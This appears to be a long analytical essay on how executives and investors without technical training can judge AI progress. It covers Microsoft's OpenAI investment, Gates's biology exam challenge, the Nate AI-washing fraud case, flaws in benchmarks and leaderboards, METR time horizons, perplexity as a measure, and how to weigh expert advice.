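This was much better evidence than a game. Microsoft's own staff had done the work, so nobody had to trust a rival's publicity. The result was measured in months, which executives without technical training could understand. The product measures supported the same conclusion. Scott had the feedback that Nadella found missing in 2018, though it came from Microsoft's own attempt rather than from OpenAI.

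But the evidence was about Google. It showed that Microsoft needed better infrastructure and more experience, which it might have acquired by building its own models. Gates concluded that it should build them. Nadella said in a deposition that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own", according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case. To back OpenAI, Microsoft also had to judge that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Nadella said that he and Scott made that judgement. They could not infer from the trouble with BERT whether OpenAI would succeed, or whether anyone would pay for a chatbot.

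Nadella seems to have made up his mind before he received the email. In his reply the same day, he forwarded it to Amy Hood, the finance chief, as a good explanation of "why I want us to do this". That casts doubt on the claim in Fortune that the exchange would "ultimately kick-start" Microsoft's AI investment (Confino, 2024). Scott's interest had grown over several months. According to GeekWire, he testified that he learned over dinner with Altman in 2018 that Reid Hoffman, a friend who sat on Microsoft's board, was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit company. Scott had wondered whether donors like Hoffman knew about OpenAI's commercial plans. The investment showed that Hoffman did, but it was no evidence about the technology.

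### A billion dollars against Gates's advice

Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board in June 2019 for $1 billion to invest in OpenAI. Scott warned in their memo that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own programme would be slow and risky. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Hood expected most of the return to come from OpenAI's spending on Azure rather than from the shares. The investment could therefore benefit Microsoft in several ways, some of which didn't require OpenAI to get close to AGI.

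Satya Nadella recalls that Bill Gates expected Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI to fail, telling him, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*).

Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and TechCentral.ie puts the value of its stake in May 2026 at $228 billion, about 17 times as much. An investment that returns 17 times the money if it succeeds and nothing if it fails breaks even on average when the chance of success is 1 ÷ 17, or about 6%. Gates could therefore have been right that Microsoft would probably lose the money, and Nadella could also have been right to invest. Nadella said in court that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). He also said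 that the return could just as easily have been zero.

Nobody knew in 2019 that the return would be 17-fold, and that figure overstates how good the original decision was, because Microsoft committed $10 billion of the $13 billion in January 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. Most of the gain is also unrealised. A Microsoft executive testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres, would pass $100 billion by June 2026, while direct revenue from the partnership had reached about $9.5 billion by March 2025.

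Microsoft invested in OpenAI in stages, which let it learn before making its largest investment. After the first $1 billion, the two companies built a supercomputer within six months, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. In 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. In 2022, Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see $100 million in revenue before the next investment, according to testimony by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president. An executive can check whether a company has met a revenue target without understanding how a language model works.

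Each stage also made it harder for Microsoft to leave the partnership. Nadella told the court that the decision was a "one-way door", because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. In April 2022 he compared the partnership to IBM's early dealings with Microsoft over the personal computer. GeekWire reports that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. By then he was more worried about depending on OpenAI than about whether its technology worked.

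### Gates's biology exam

Bill Gates had unusually good access to OpenAI. He began visiting in 2016 and saw its robot arm, its Dota program and its early language models. Even so, he later told Sam Altman that he had been "very skeptical", according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024).

Gates's knowledge of software may have contributed to his doubts. He said in a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast that he had expected computers to store knowledge in an explicit form that people could inspect, as conventional programs do. A language model instead picks up its knowledge through statistical training, and nobody can point to where it keeps a particular fact. Collins and Evans's idea of referred expertise suggests that experience in a related field helps people judge a new one, but Gates's experience seems to have given him the wrong expectation.

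In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*, Bill Gates describes challenging OpenAI in mid-2022 to build an AI that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take for college credit. The AI had to answer questions it hadn't been specifically trained for. Gates chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as facts, and he expected the challenge to take two or three years.

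OpenAI returned in September with an early version of GPT-4. It got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right, wrote outstanding answers to six open-ended ones, and received a 5, the highest grade. Gates called it the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, the windows and icons he first saw in 1980.

The exam was a good way for Gates to judge progress because he had chosen it, and said what result would impress him, before he saw any answers. That made it hard for him to dismiss a pass afterwards, or for OpenAI to replace the exam with something its model did better. The score was also far above the 15 or so out of 60 expected from guessing with four options per question. Because Gates had said how long he expected it to take, he also learned that he had been wrong about the pace of progress as well as the method.

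Gates couldn't verify that the questions were new to the model. OpenAI knew for months which exam he had in mind, and the model's training text might have included similar questions and answers. It is also unclear how independent the marking was. Gates wrote that an outside expert scored the exam, while according to the New York Times account that Bailey quotes in *Ego, Fear and Money*, a Ms. Voss graded the answers. Independence matters little for multiple-choice questions, which anyone can mark with an answer key, but more for the six written answers.

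Nor could one exam show how reliable the model would be at work. Even for very similar questions, one mistake in 60 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%. The question it got wrong was revealing, too. Gates recalled that the model had done so well that the people in the room first assumed they were the ones who were mistaken. The cause turned out to be a weakness in mathematics, which they would hardly have expected in a student with a nearly perfect biology score. Sébastien Bubeck, an AI researcher who had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, made a related point in the podcast about the US medical licensing exam. It is a great test for people, he said, but it doesn't ask the right questions of an AI. (Standard benchmarks have some of the same problems.)

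Gates had doubted that a language model could learn biology well enough to help create new medicines, and passing an exam is only weak evidence that it could. In his essay, he also predicted that models' wrong answers to maths problems and their invented facts would be largely fixed in less than two years. He was roughly right about maths. Invented facts were harder to fix, and Bubeck said in 2025 that the problem was still not fully solved.

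Bubeck, a specialist, had been as wrong as Gates, and he changed his mind within a few minutes. He had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this type could never reason, and he brought Gates an example of a problem he believed they would never solve. Gates suggested asking the new model, which solved it immediately. This was only one question, but it was a better check than the exam in one respect, because OpenAI could hardly have prepared for a question from Bubeck's unfinished research.

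### The shopping app that people operated

A demonstration can also mislead an investor. Nate, a New York start-up, offered an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any shopping site. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, brought a civil case for AI washing. The account below is based on their allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted.

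According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of one venture fund successfully bought something through the app before the fund invested. The employee then asked Saniger how often "a human needs to get involved". He answered in February 2020 that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. But contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand. Two funds invested $4 million each within about five weeks.

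The employee asked the right question, but asked the person with the most reason to lie. The successful test purchase was also no evidence that the AI worked. A purchase would have succeeded perhaps 95% of the time if the app had worked as Saniger described, and about as often with workers completing the orders.

Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that staff could complete the investors' orders promptly. The following checks require no knowledge of machine learning.

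| What investors heard | A check that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|
| More than 90% of purchases need no human | Choose five past orders at random and ask for the computer records of each |
| An order takes about 10 seconds | Place orders from an unknown email address, at odd hours, and time them |
| Neural networks can use any shop's website | Name an obscure shop and watch an engineer run the software on it |
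| The app works "without human intervention" | Look for payments to contractors in the accounts, and ask what they do |

Five orders would be enough for the first check. If 93% of purchases were automatic, the chance that five random ones all needed a person would be 0.07⁵, or less than two in a million. For the second check, investors would have had to look at how long a secret order took, because workers would have completed it too, only more slowly.

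Asking for Nate's own figures was an even simpler check. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* describes a dashboard that displayed the automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and sometimes called the data a trade secret. That should have worried people, because disclosing a percentage doesn't reveal how the software works. Checking whether Nate employed real AI staff would have been less useful, because it had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the AI never could complete purchases consistently.

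Owning part of Nate didn't give investors better information. In June 2021, more than a year after its first investment, the fund whose employee had tested the app invested another $5.4 million in a round that raised about $34 million. That month, a member of Nate's automation staff told Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Most employees didn't know this either, because Saniger had told the engineers not to discuss the AI's progress with them.

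Nate began using simpler automated programs, or bots, that autumn. They completed a significant share of orders but worked only on sites they had been trained to use. After that, the automation rate alone could have misled investors, so the test with an obscure shop would have been the more important check.

Journalists at The Information, a technology news site, first reported the allegations in 2022, according to Gizmodo. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

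### Why these cases became public

Microsoft's emails are available because OpenAI became valuable enough to prompt a lawsuit. GeekWire notes that the exhibits in the Musk case are a partial record, selected to support his claims. Nobody has sued over the laboratories that Microsoft turned down and that later failed, so the documents can't show how often Scott's scepticism saved the company money.

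These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate for executives, investors or the checks they use, because outcomes affect which cases become public. Suppose executives reject 100 laboratories, of which 95 fail and five become famous. If only the emails about the famous five come out, readers will see five rejections that look foolish, although the executives were right 95% of the time. Fraud cases have a similar bias. If Nate's AI had started working in 2021, its investors might have made money and never learned that people, rather than software, had placed the early orders.

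A single case can disprove a rule that allows no exceptions. Shum and Gates both visited OpenAI and were unimpressed, so access doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise important work. Bubeck's failed proof shows that specialist knowledge doesn't guarantee it either. Measuring how often access and training help would take studies of many more people.

Documents written at the time are also more reliable than later memories. Scott's emails record his doubts in 2018 and his reversal in 2019, and he wrote them before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out. The story of Gates's exam relies on recollection, and the details vary. The time between the challenge and the result is about three months in his essay, five in the New York Times, and about six in his 2025 interview. In all three versions, the result came far sooner than the two or three years he expected. Nadella's story about the billion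 dollars calls for more caution, because he told it in 2025, after the investment had made him look right and Gates wrong.

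## Benchmarks and other tests as aids to judgement

Gates didn't need to know how a language model works to understand a score of 59 out of 60 in biology, which is why tests appeal to people who can't follow the research. Testers produce such a score by choosing a set of tasks, deciding which instructions and tools the model gets, marking the answers and taking an average. Each of these choices can change the score even if the model stays the same, and a published percentage doesn't show how they were made.

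Test scores have influenced AI funding for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA, on which the most advanced AI did no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. The result helped bring on a long slump in interest and funding, which ended in 2012 when a neural network easily beat its rivals on the ImageNet test. Today's language models are themselves statistical, so anyone who used the 1987 scores to judge what computers could learn to do reached the wrong conclusion, even though the test was sound.

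### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include published test questions and their answers. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model can solve 60% of questions it hasn't seen. If its training text contained the answers to 100 of the questions and it remembers them all, it will get 100 + 0.6 × 400 = 340 right, or 68%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell this model from a better one that had seen none of the answers.

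In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured the problem by writing about a thousand new school maths questions that closely matched a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions than on the benchmark, while the leading models scored about the same on both. The benchmark had therefore overstated the ability of some developers' models more than others.

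Executives can't inspect a model's training text, but they can ask whether the test questions were secret or newer than the model. However, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that some private evaluators hide all or part of how they test, so outsiders have to trust them.

### The best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, has no answer key that could leak. Visitors type a prompt, receive replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating, and the difference between two ratings implies how often one model should beat the other. With a 100-point lead, the expected share of wins is

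1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Singh and colleagues also entered several versions of their own in the real Arena, and found that a developer could get a higher score this way even when the versions were identical.

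The same thing can happen on an ordinary benchmark. If a model's true success rate is 70%, its score on 200 questions will typically be about three points too high or too low. A developer who tests ten equally good versions, with independent errors, and publishes only the highest score can expect to report about 75%. None of the scores is falsified, but readers don't know about the other nine.

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on the Arena in the months before the release in April 2025. Meta then announced a score of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download. When the Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. The Arena's operators said Meta should have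 made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters.

An investor who took the announcement at face value would have thought Meta was almost level with the leader. The investor could have caught the mistake just by asking whether the model that earned the score was the one Meta was offering. Finding out how many versions Meta had tried was harder, because few people outside the companies knew about the private tests until Singh and colleagues published their study.

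### Scores that stop separating the leaders

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models complete nearly all of its tasks. Their scores then bunch near the top, and small errors in the test can decide which model ranks first. The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, but *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) argues that much of the trouble comes from marking each attempt as simply a pass or a fail.

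Hu re-scored published results from eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software faults to fix, the score gaps between neighbouring agents in the top ten were smaller than the error in the benchmark's own tests. On ALE-Bench, a programming contest, the top ten agents had different contest scores but tied when scored only on whether they beat the median human. In a new run of a third benchmark, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on the quantity that had been reduced to pass or fail.

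A one-point lead near the top of a benchmark table may mean nothing, and systems with the same score can differ in ways that matter to a buyer. For example, if two agents both make a slow program fast enough to pass a test, but one agent's version runs ten times faster than the other's, a company with large computing bills should care which agent it buys.

METR's time horizons had a similar problem in early 2026, because its January set of tasks contained few that the newest models failed. Cotra notes that the set had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that for most of the long ones, METR had estimated how long humans take rather than measuring it. This is partly why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain. Small decisions in the analysis also mattered more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' horizons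 by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

### Three scores on ARC-AGI-3

Testers also have to choose a setup that connects the model to the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100% score.

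| Score | What an investor could conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% (March) | Leading models couldn't learn these games, although people could | Which developer was ahead; how far the models were from succeeding |
| 70.3%, standard setup (November) | Models had improved enormously at this kind of task in eight months | Whether the skill carries over to paid work |
| 100%, adapted setup (November) | With the right software around it, the model could solve the whole test | How rivals would do with equally careful preparation; how much harder a task it could manage |

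The 70.3% is the right figure to compare with those from March or from other developers, provided they also used the standard setup. Astra wasn't first on that setup, since Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Somebody who compared OpenAI's 100% with Anthropic's 79% would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The 100% shouldn't be dismissed as cheating either, because companies also adapt the setup when they use a model. They write instructions, connect tools and adjust them until the results improve, so an investor who wants to know what customers could eventually get from Astra may learn more from the adapted run. A customer with no engineers to do this should expect less.

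None of the three scores means AI became 70 or 100 times better. A model that nearly understands a game may still fail every time, and a modest improvement can then turn most of those failures into successes.

Scores can also leave out attempts where a model gave no answer. Fronset's *Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a quality score of 9.6 out of 10 for extracting structured data and MiniMax M3 a score of 9.36, but Kimi answered on 76% of attempts and MiniMax on 58%. If each missing answer counts as zero, the scores fall to about 7.3 and 5.4. Fronset sells help with choosing models, so it has a reason to stress how confusing the choice is. Still, its policy of not ranking a model on a task until the score is precise to within 0.2 points is sensible. Under that rule, it couldn't rank 74% of the 11,284 combinations it had measured.

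### Tests unlike the job

Even an honest, precise score may measure a task that differs from the work the AI will do. Angela Aristidou, a professor at University College London, argues that people almost never use AI the way testers benchmark it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, retells her example of medical imaging models that reached 98% accuracy on a benchmark but caused delays in hospitals. The benchmark tested how well the models read scans, but in a hospital several specialists discuss the patient before deciding on treatment, and the models didn't fit into that process.

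According to Parekh, coding benchmarks are popular because code either runs or fails, so testers get a clear result in seconds. A market analysis can't be checked this way. Two models can write two plausible analyses with plenty of citations, and the buyer may not find out for a year which one was right. Developers therefore advertise their models with scores from work that is easy to mark, even though many customers buy them for harder-to-mark work such as market analysis.

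Even in software, AI did much worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than estimates based on METR's chart suggested.

### Progress on work that is hard to score

METR's time horizons express AI progress in hours, a unit everybody understands. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes businesspeople as well as researchers endlessly posting METR's chart of these horizons on X.

In the November 2026 update that put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that require judgement. Those results are harder to interpret. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, though its staff found none of the designs useful. Models are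 evidently getting better at this kind of work, but METR researcher Matt Putz expects a trend to remain difficult to establish.

This is partly because of how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt, but much less well for choosing a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. Human experts also depend on prompt, clear feedback. AI is therefore likely to improve fastest at the work executives can judge most easily.

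Choosing a product line or an acquisition is closer to METR's judgement tasks than to its coding tasks. A time horizon of 27 hours gives almost no information about whether a model could choose well.

Even for software, the number of hours depends on decisions that no chart shows. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for them would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

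### How quickly an impression goes out of date

An executive who tried a model some time ago can estimate how far the length of tasks that AI can do has moved since then:

error factor = 2^(months since last look ÷ doubling time in months).

The table uses METR's latest doubling time and the seven months that it originally reported.

| Time since last look | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
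|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.3 |
| 18 months | 32 | 5.9 |

At the faster rate, someone who learned a year ago that the best models could usually complete a two-hour programming task should now expect them to complete one that takes about 20 hours. To keep that estimate accurate to within a factor of two, they would have to update it every three or four months, but many boards review strategy once a year.

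The formula covers only the length of tasks in METR's set, most of them in software. A tenfold longer horizon doesn't make a model ten times as useful, or ten times as good at reading contracts. The rate may also change. After METR's January update, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. The November figures don't yet show a slowdown.

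An old impression can also be too optimistic. Someone who saw a polished demonstration a year ago and concluded that AI could run a whole department may still be overestimating it, however short the doubling time.

### A measure without exam questions

In late 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a measure that doesn't use exam questions or tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Testers then give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each piece that really came next:

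perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

If a model gave the correct piece a probability of 25% every time, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which it measures on its internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

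The measure avoids some of the faults of benchmarks. Text from inside a company shouldn't be in public training data, and there is no 100% mark at which good models bunch together. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. But according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

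Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply. Lower loss and a higher capability index are better.

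| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had easily the lowest loss of the four models but came third on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

Kaplan also objected that developers could change the number by adjusting how they train the model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather combine measures of overall ability, of how well models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Any limit would bind both companies, so both have a stake in the outcome.

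Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, newer models still improved on older ones with the same perplexity, at about 52% of the rate of the best such models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once developers had a reason to put all their effort into training that improves models without lowering perplexity.

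The measure's history is the best reason for investors not to rely on it alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Anyone who followed only this number would have concluded that OpenAI was stuck, while its models went from answering questions to completing hours of programming work. Loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, although the researcher Toby Ord suggests the curve's shape could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

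Outsiders also cannot use the published numbers to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, because each company tests on its own code. They can learn only from the direction and steepness of each company's curve. But a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 has no obvious meaning for a business, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

### When rankings hold up but scores don't

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, thinks they can still identify the better model despite these faults. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers broke the statistical rules by using the same test questions for years, and the field advanced anyway.

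Hardt's case rests largely on ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image-recognition models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, so their published accuracy was a poor guide to their performance even on very similar pictures. But the models ranked in almost the same order. Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen later built a dataset of the same size with very different images, trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, and found that they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

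This can happen because a fault that affects every model about equally raises or lowers all the scores. If a test gives every model ten points too many, the best model still comes first. This reasoning fails when the fault favours one developer, as it did when Meta entered its customised model in the Arena and when OpenAI ran ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup.

Language models are more exposed to this problem than the ImageNet models were, because each developer chooses its own training data and some train their models more than others on the kind of task in the test. Hardt and colleagues have proposed training every model on the same practice material before testing it. When they did this, newer models lost much of their apparent advantage over older ones of similar size and training effort. An investor can't arrange that, but can check whether a developer leads on several tests that different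 organisations run under their own standard conditions.

A reliable ranking would help someone choose between AI developers. It wouldn't help much in judging how fast AI is progressing, which requires scores that are comparable over time, or whether the best model is good enough for a particular task, such as approving invoices.

### Do benchmarks improve decisions?

There seems to be no direct evidence that benchmarks improve the judgement of executives or investors. The closest studies, by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux, examined how people generalise from a model's answers, but participants saw individual answers rather than published scores. Forecasters in AI Digest's survey saw the latest score before they predicted the next one, and did well on several benchmarks, but the survey had no comparison group that predicted without seeing the latest score.

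A precise benchmark score may do harm by making buyers more confident without improving their choices, especially if a salesperson picked the score. To test this, a researcher could ask a few hundred managers to choose an AI product for a job on which the researcher had already measured each product's performance. A random half of the managers would see benchmark scores before choosing. The researcher could also give some of that half the test conditions, to learn whether a warning about the setup helps or people ignore it.

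### Testing AI on a company's own work

A company that is about to buy AI can avoid many of these problems by writing a private test. The cases should be a random sample of recent work, such as 250 customer complaints from the past quarter. If managers pick the cases, they'll probably choose interesting ones and leave out the dull ones that make up most of the job. Before anyone sees an AI answer, staff should write down the score that would justify buying and, for each case, the correct result or the rules for marking it.

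The people who mark the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them, and some answers by the company's own staff should be mixed in. Staff make mistakes too, and a model that is right 85% of the time looks better if they are right 82% of the time. An attempt that produces no answer should count as a failure. The company should also record the exact model, instructions, tools and cost, since a change in any of them could change the result.

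How many cases it needs depends on the question. To estimate a success rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the number is roughly

n = (1.96 ÷ m)² × p × (1 − p).

| What the company wants to know | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| A success rate near 80%, to within 10 points | About 60 |
| A success rate near 80%, to within 5 points | About 250 |
| Whether one model beats another by 10 points | About 155 |
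| Whether one model beats another by 5 points | About 470 |
| Whether serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases | About 300, with no serious errors among them |

The two comparisons assume that both models do the same cases, that one succeeds and the other fails on 20% of cases (for the 10-point difference) or 15% (for the 5-point one), and that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the models did different cases, detecting the 5-point difference would take about 900 cases per model, because one model might get easier cases by luck. The last row is based on the chance that 300 cases would contain no serious errors if such errors happened in 1% of cases, which is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

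A dozen cases, about as many as a busy executive might try in an afternoon, can reveal only very large differences. If a model gets 10 of the 12 right, its true success rate could be from about 52% to 98%.

A company's own tests can also mislead it in the same way that the Arena misled its readers. If it tries five models on 60 cases and each has a true success rate of 80%, the best score will average about 86%. The company should keep some cases aside and run the winner on those before signing a contract. It should also use reserved cases to check instructions that staff have improved by trial and error, because these may fit the practice cases better than the real work. Suppliers shouldn't see any of the cases, and the contract should forbid them from training on any data that passes through their systems.

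Work without a clear right answer, such as a market analysis, can be judged by comparison. Two experienced people can separately read unlabelled pairs of analyses, one from each model, and choose which they would rather use. They can then check how often they agree. If they agree on only half of the pairs, which is what chance would produce, this suggests that the company lacks a shared standard for a good analysis, and their choices are weak evidence about which model is better.

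Marking 250 cases at ten minutes each takes about 42 hours, which costs little compared with most AI contracts. The buyer can reuse much of the preparation when a new model comes out, which at the current pace may happen less than six months into the first contract.

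## Expert advisers, technical directors and outside evaluators

A company can test whether a model handles its customer complaints well, but it can't test which developer will be ahead in two years or how much of developers' research AI will soon do. For such questions, executives and investors usually turn to an expert, and then they have to judge the expert without knowing the subject.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't settle the question directly. The novice can still draw on five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

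### Goldman's five tests, applied to AI

Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, so Goldman suggests watching how two disagreeing experts answer each other's objections. An expert who keeps answering them well may know more, or may just have more practice at debating. Some arguments about AI need so little background that any director who can read a table can follow them. For example, when Kaplan objected to comparing models by how well they predict text, his figures showed that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was much less capable.

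Agreement among other experts is additional evidence only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Goldman gives the example of a guru with a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru says. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. In AI, experts often disagree. LEAP's experts, for example, differed widely on whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

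Credentials show that other experts have approved of someone's work, which helps rule out impostors. They are much weaker evidence that the person can predict what AI will do in practice. The machine-learning specialists who made forecasts for METR's 2025 trial expected AI to speed up experienced programmers a great deal, but it slowed them down.

If only one of two experts has money at stake, a novice has a reason to prefer the other, but this rarely settles whom to trust about AI. Developers' staff often hold shares, consultants sell help with adopting AI, and some critics earn their living from criticism. People with no stake tend to be further from the work and so know less about unreleased models. An adviser's interests are a reason to discount a claim or ask for evidence, but not to believe the opposite.

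Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Few people can follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether an eclipse comes when the astronomer predicted. A client can likewise ask an adviser for old forecasts of benchmark scores and developers' revenues and check them. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be checked this way, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with long-term beliefs. A good record is therefore a reason for clients to trust an adviser about next year's models, but it doesn't give them much reason to trust the same adviser's date for AGI.

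### How much a second opinion adds

Clients who can't tell which expert is best can ask several and average their answers. This helps less when the experts make the same mistakes.

Suppose that all the advisers are equally good, that their errors have variance s² (the average squared error), and that the errors of any two have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. Adding up k advisers' errors gives k variances of s² and k(k − 1) shared terms of r × s². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

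s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ k).

The typical error is the square root of this. The table shows how much smaller it is than one adviser's.

| Advisers | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| 5 | 55% | 40% | 23% | 8% |
| 20 | 78% | 51% | 28% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 55% | 29% | 11% |

If advisers' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, five advisers reduce the typical error by only about 23%, and hiring 15 more reduces it by another five percentage points. Two advisers whose mistakes are unrelated do as well as an unlimited number whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

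AI experts' mistakes do seem to be correlated, although nobody appears to have measured by how much. In spring 2026, the median forecasts of LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public all implied that growth in time horizons would slow sharply. Averaging the three would have produced another forecast that was too low. (Group medians did beat typical individuals in the 2022 tournament, where the questions covered many subjects.)

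Adding an adviser can also make the average worse. If a second adviser's errors are unrelated to the first's but typically twice as large, a simple average of the two has a typical error 12% larger than the first adviser's alone. Giving the better adviser 80% of the weight would make the error 11% smaller than that adviser's alone, but the client would have to know which adviser was better. Metaculus found a similar pattern when it combined forecasts from AI programs in early 2026. Teams of the best two to ten programs performed about equally well, but larger teams, which included weaker programs, did worse.

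A board that wants a second opinion should look for someone with different information from its first adviser. A person who runs AI systems at a bank and a person who tests new models for a living are probably less likely to make the same mistakes than two former colleagues from the same laboratory. Collecting their answers before they talk to each other also helps.

### Technical knowledge in the boardroom

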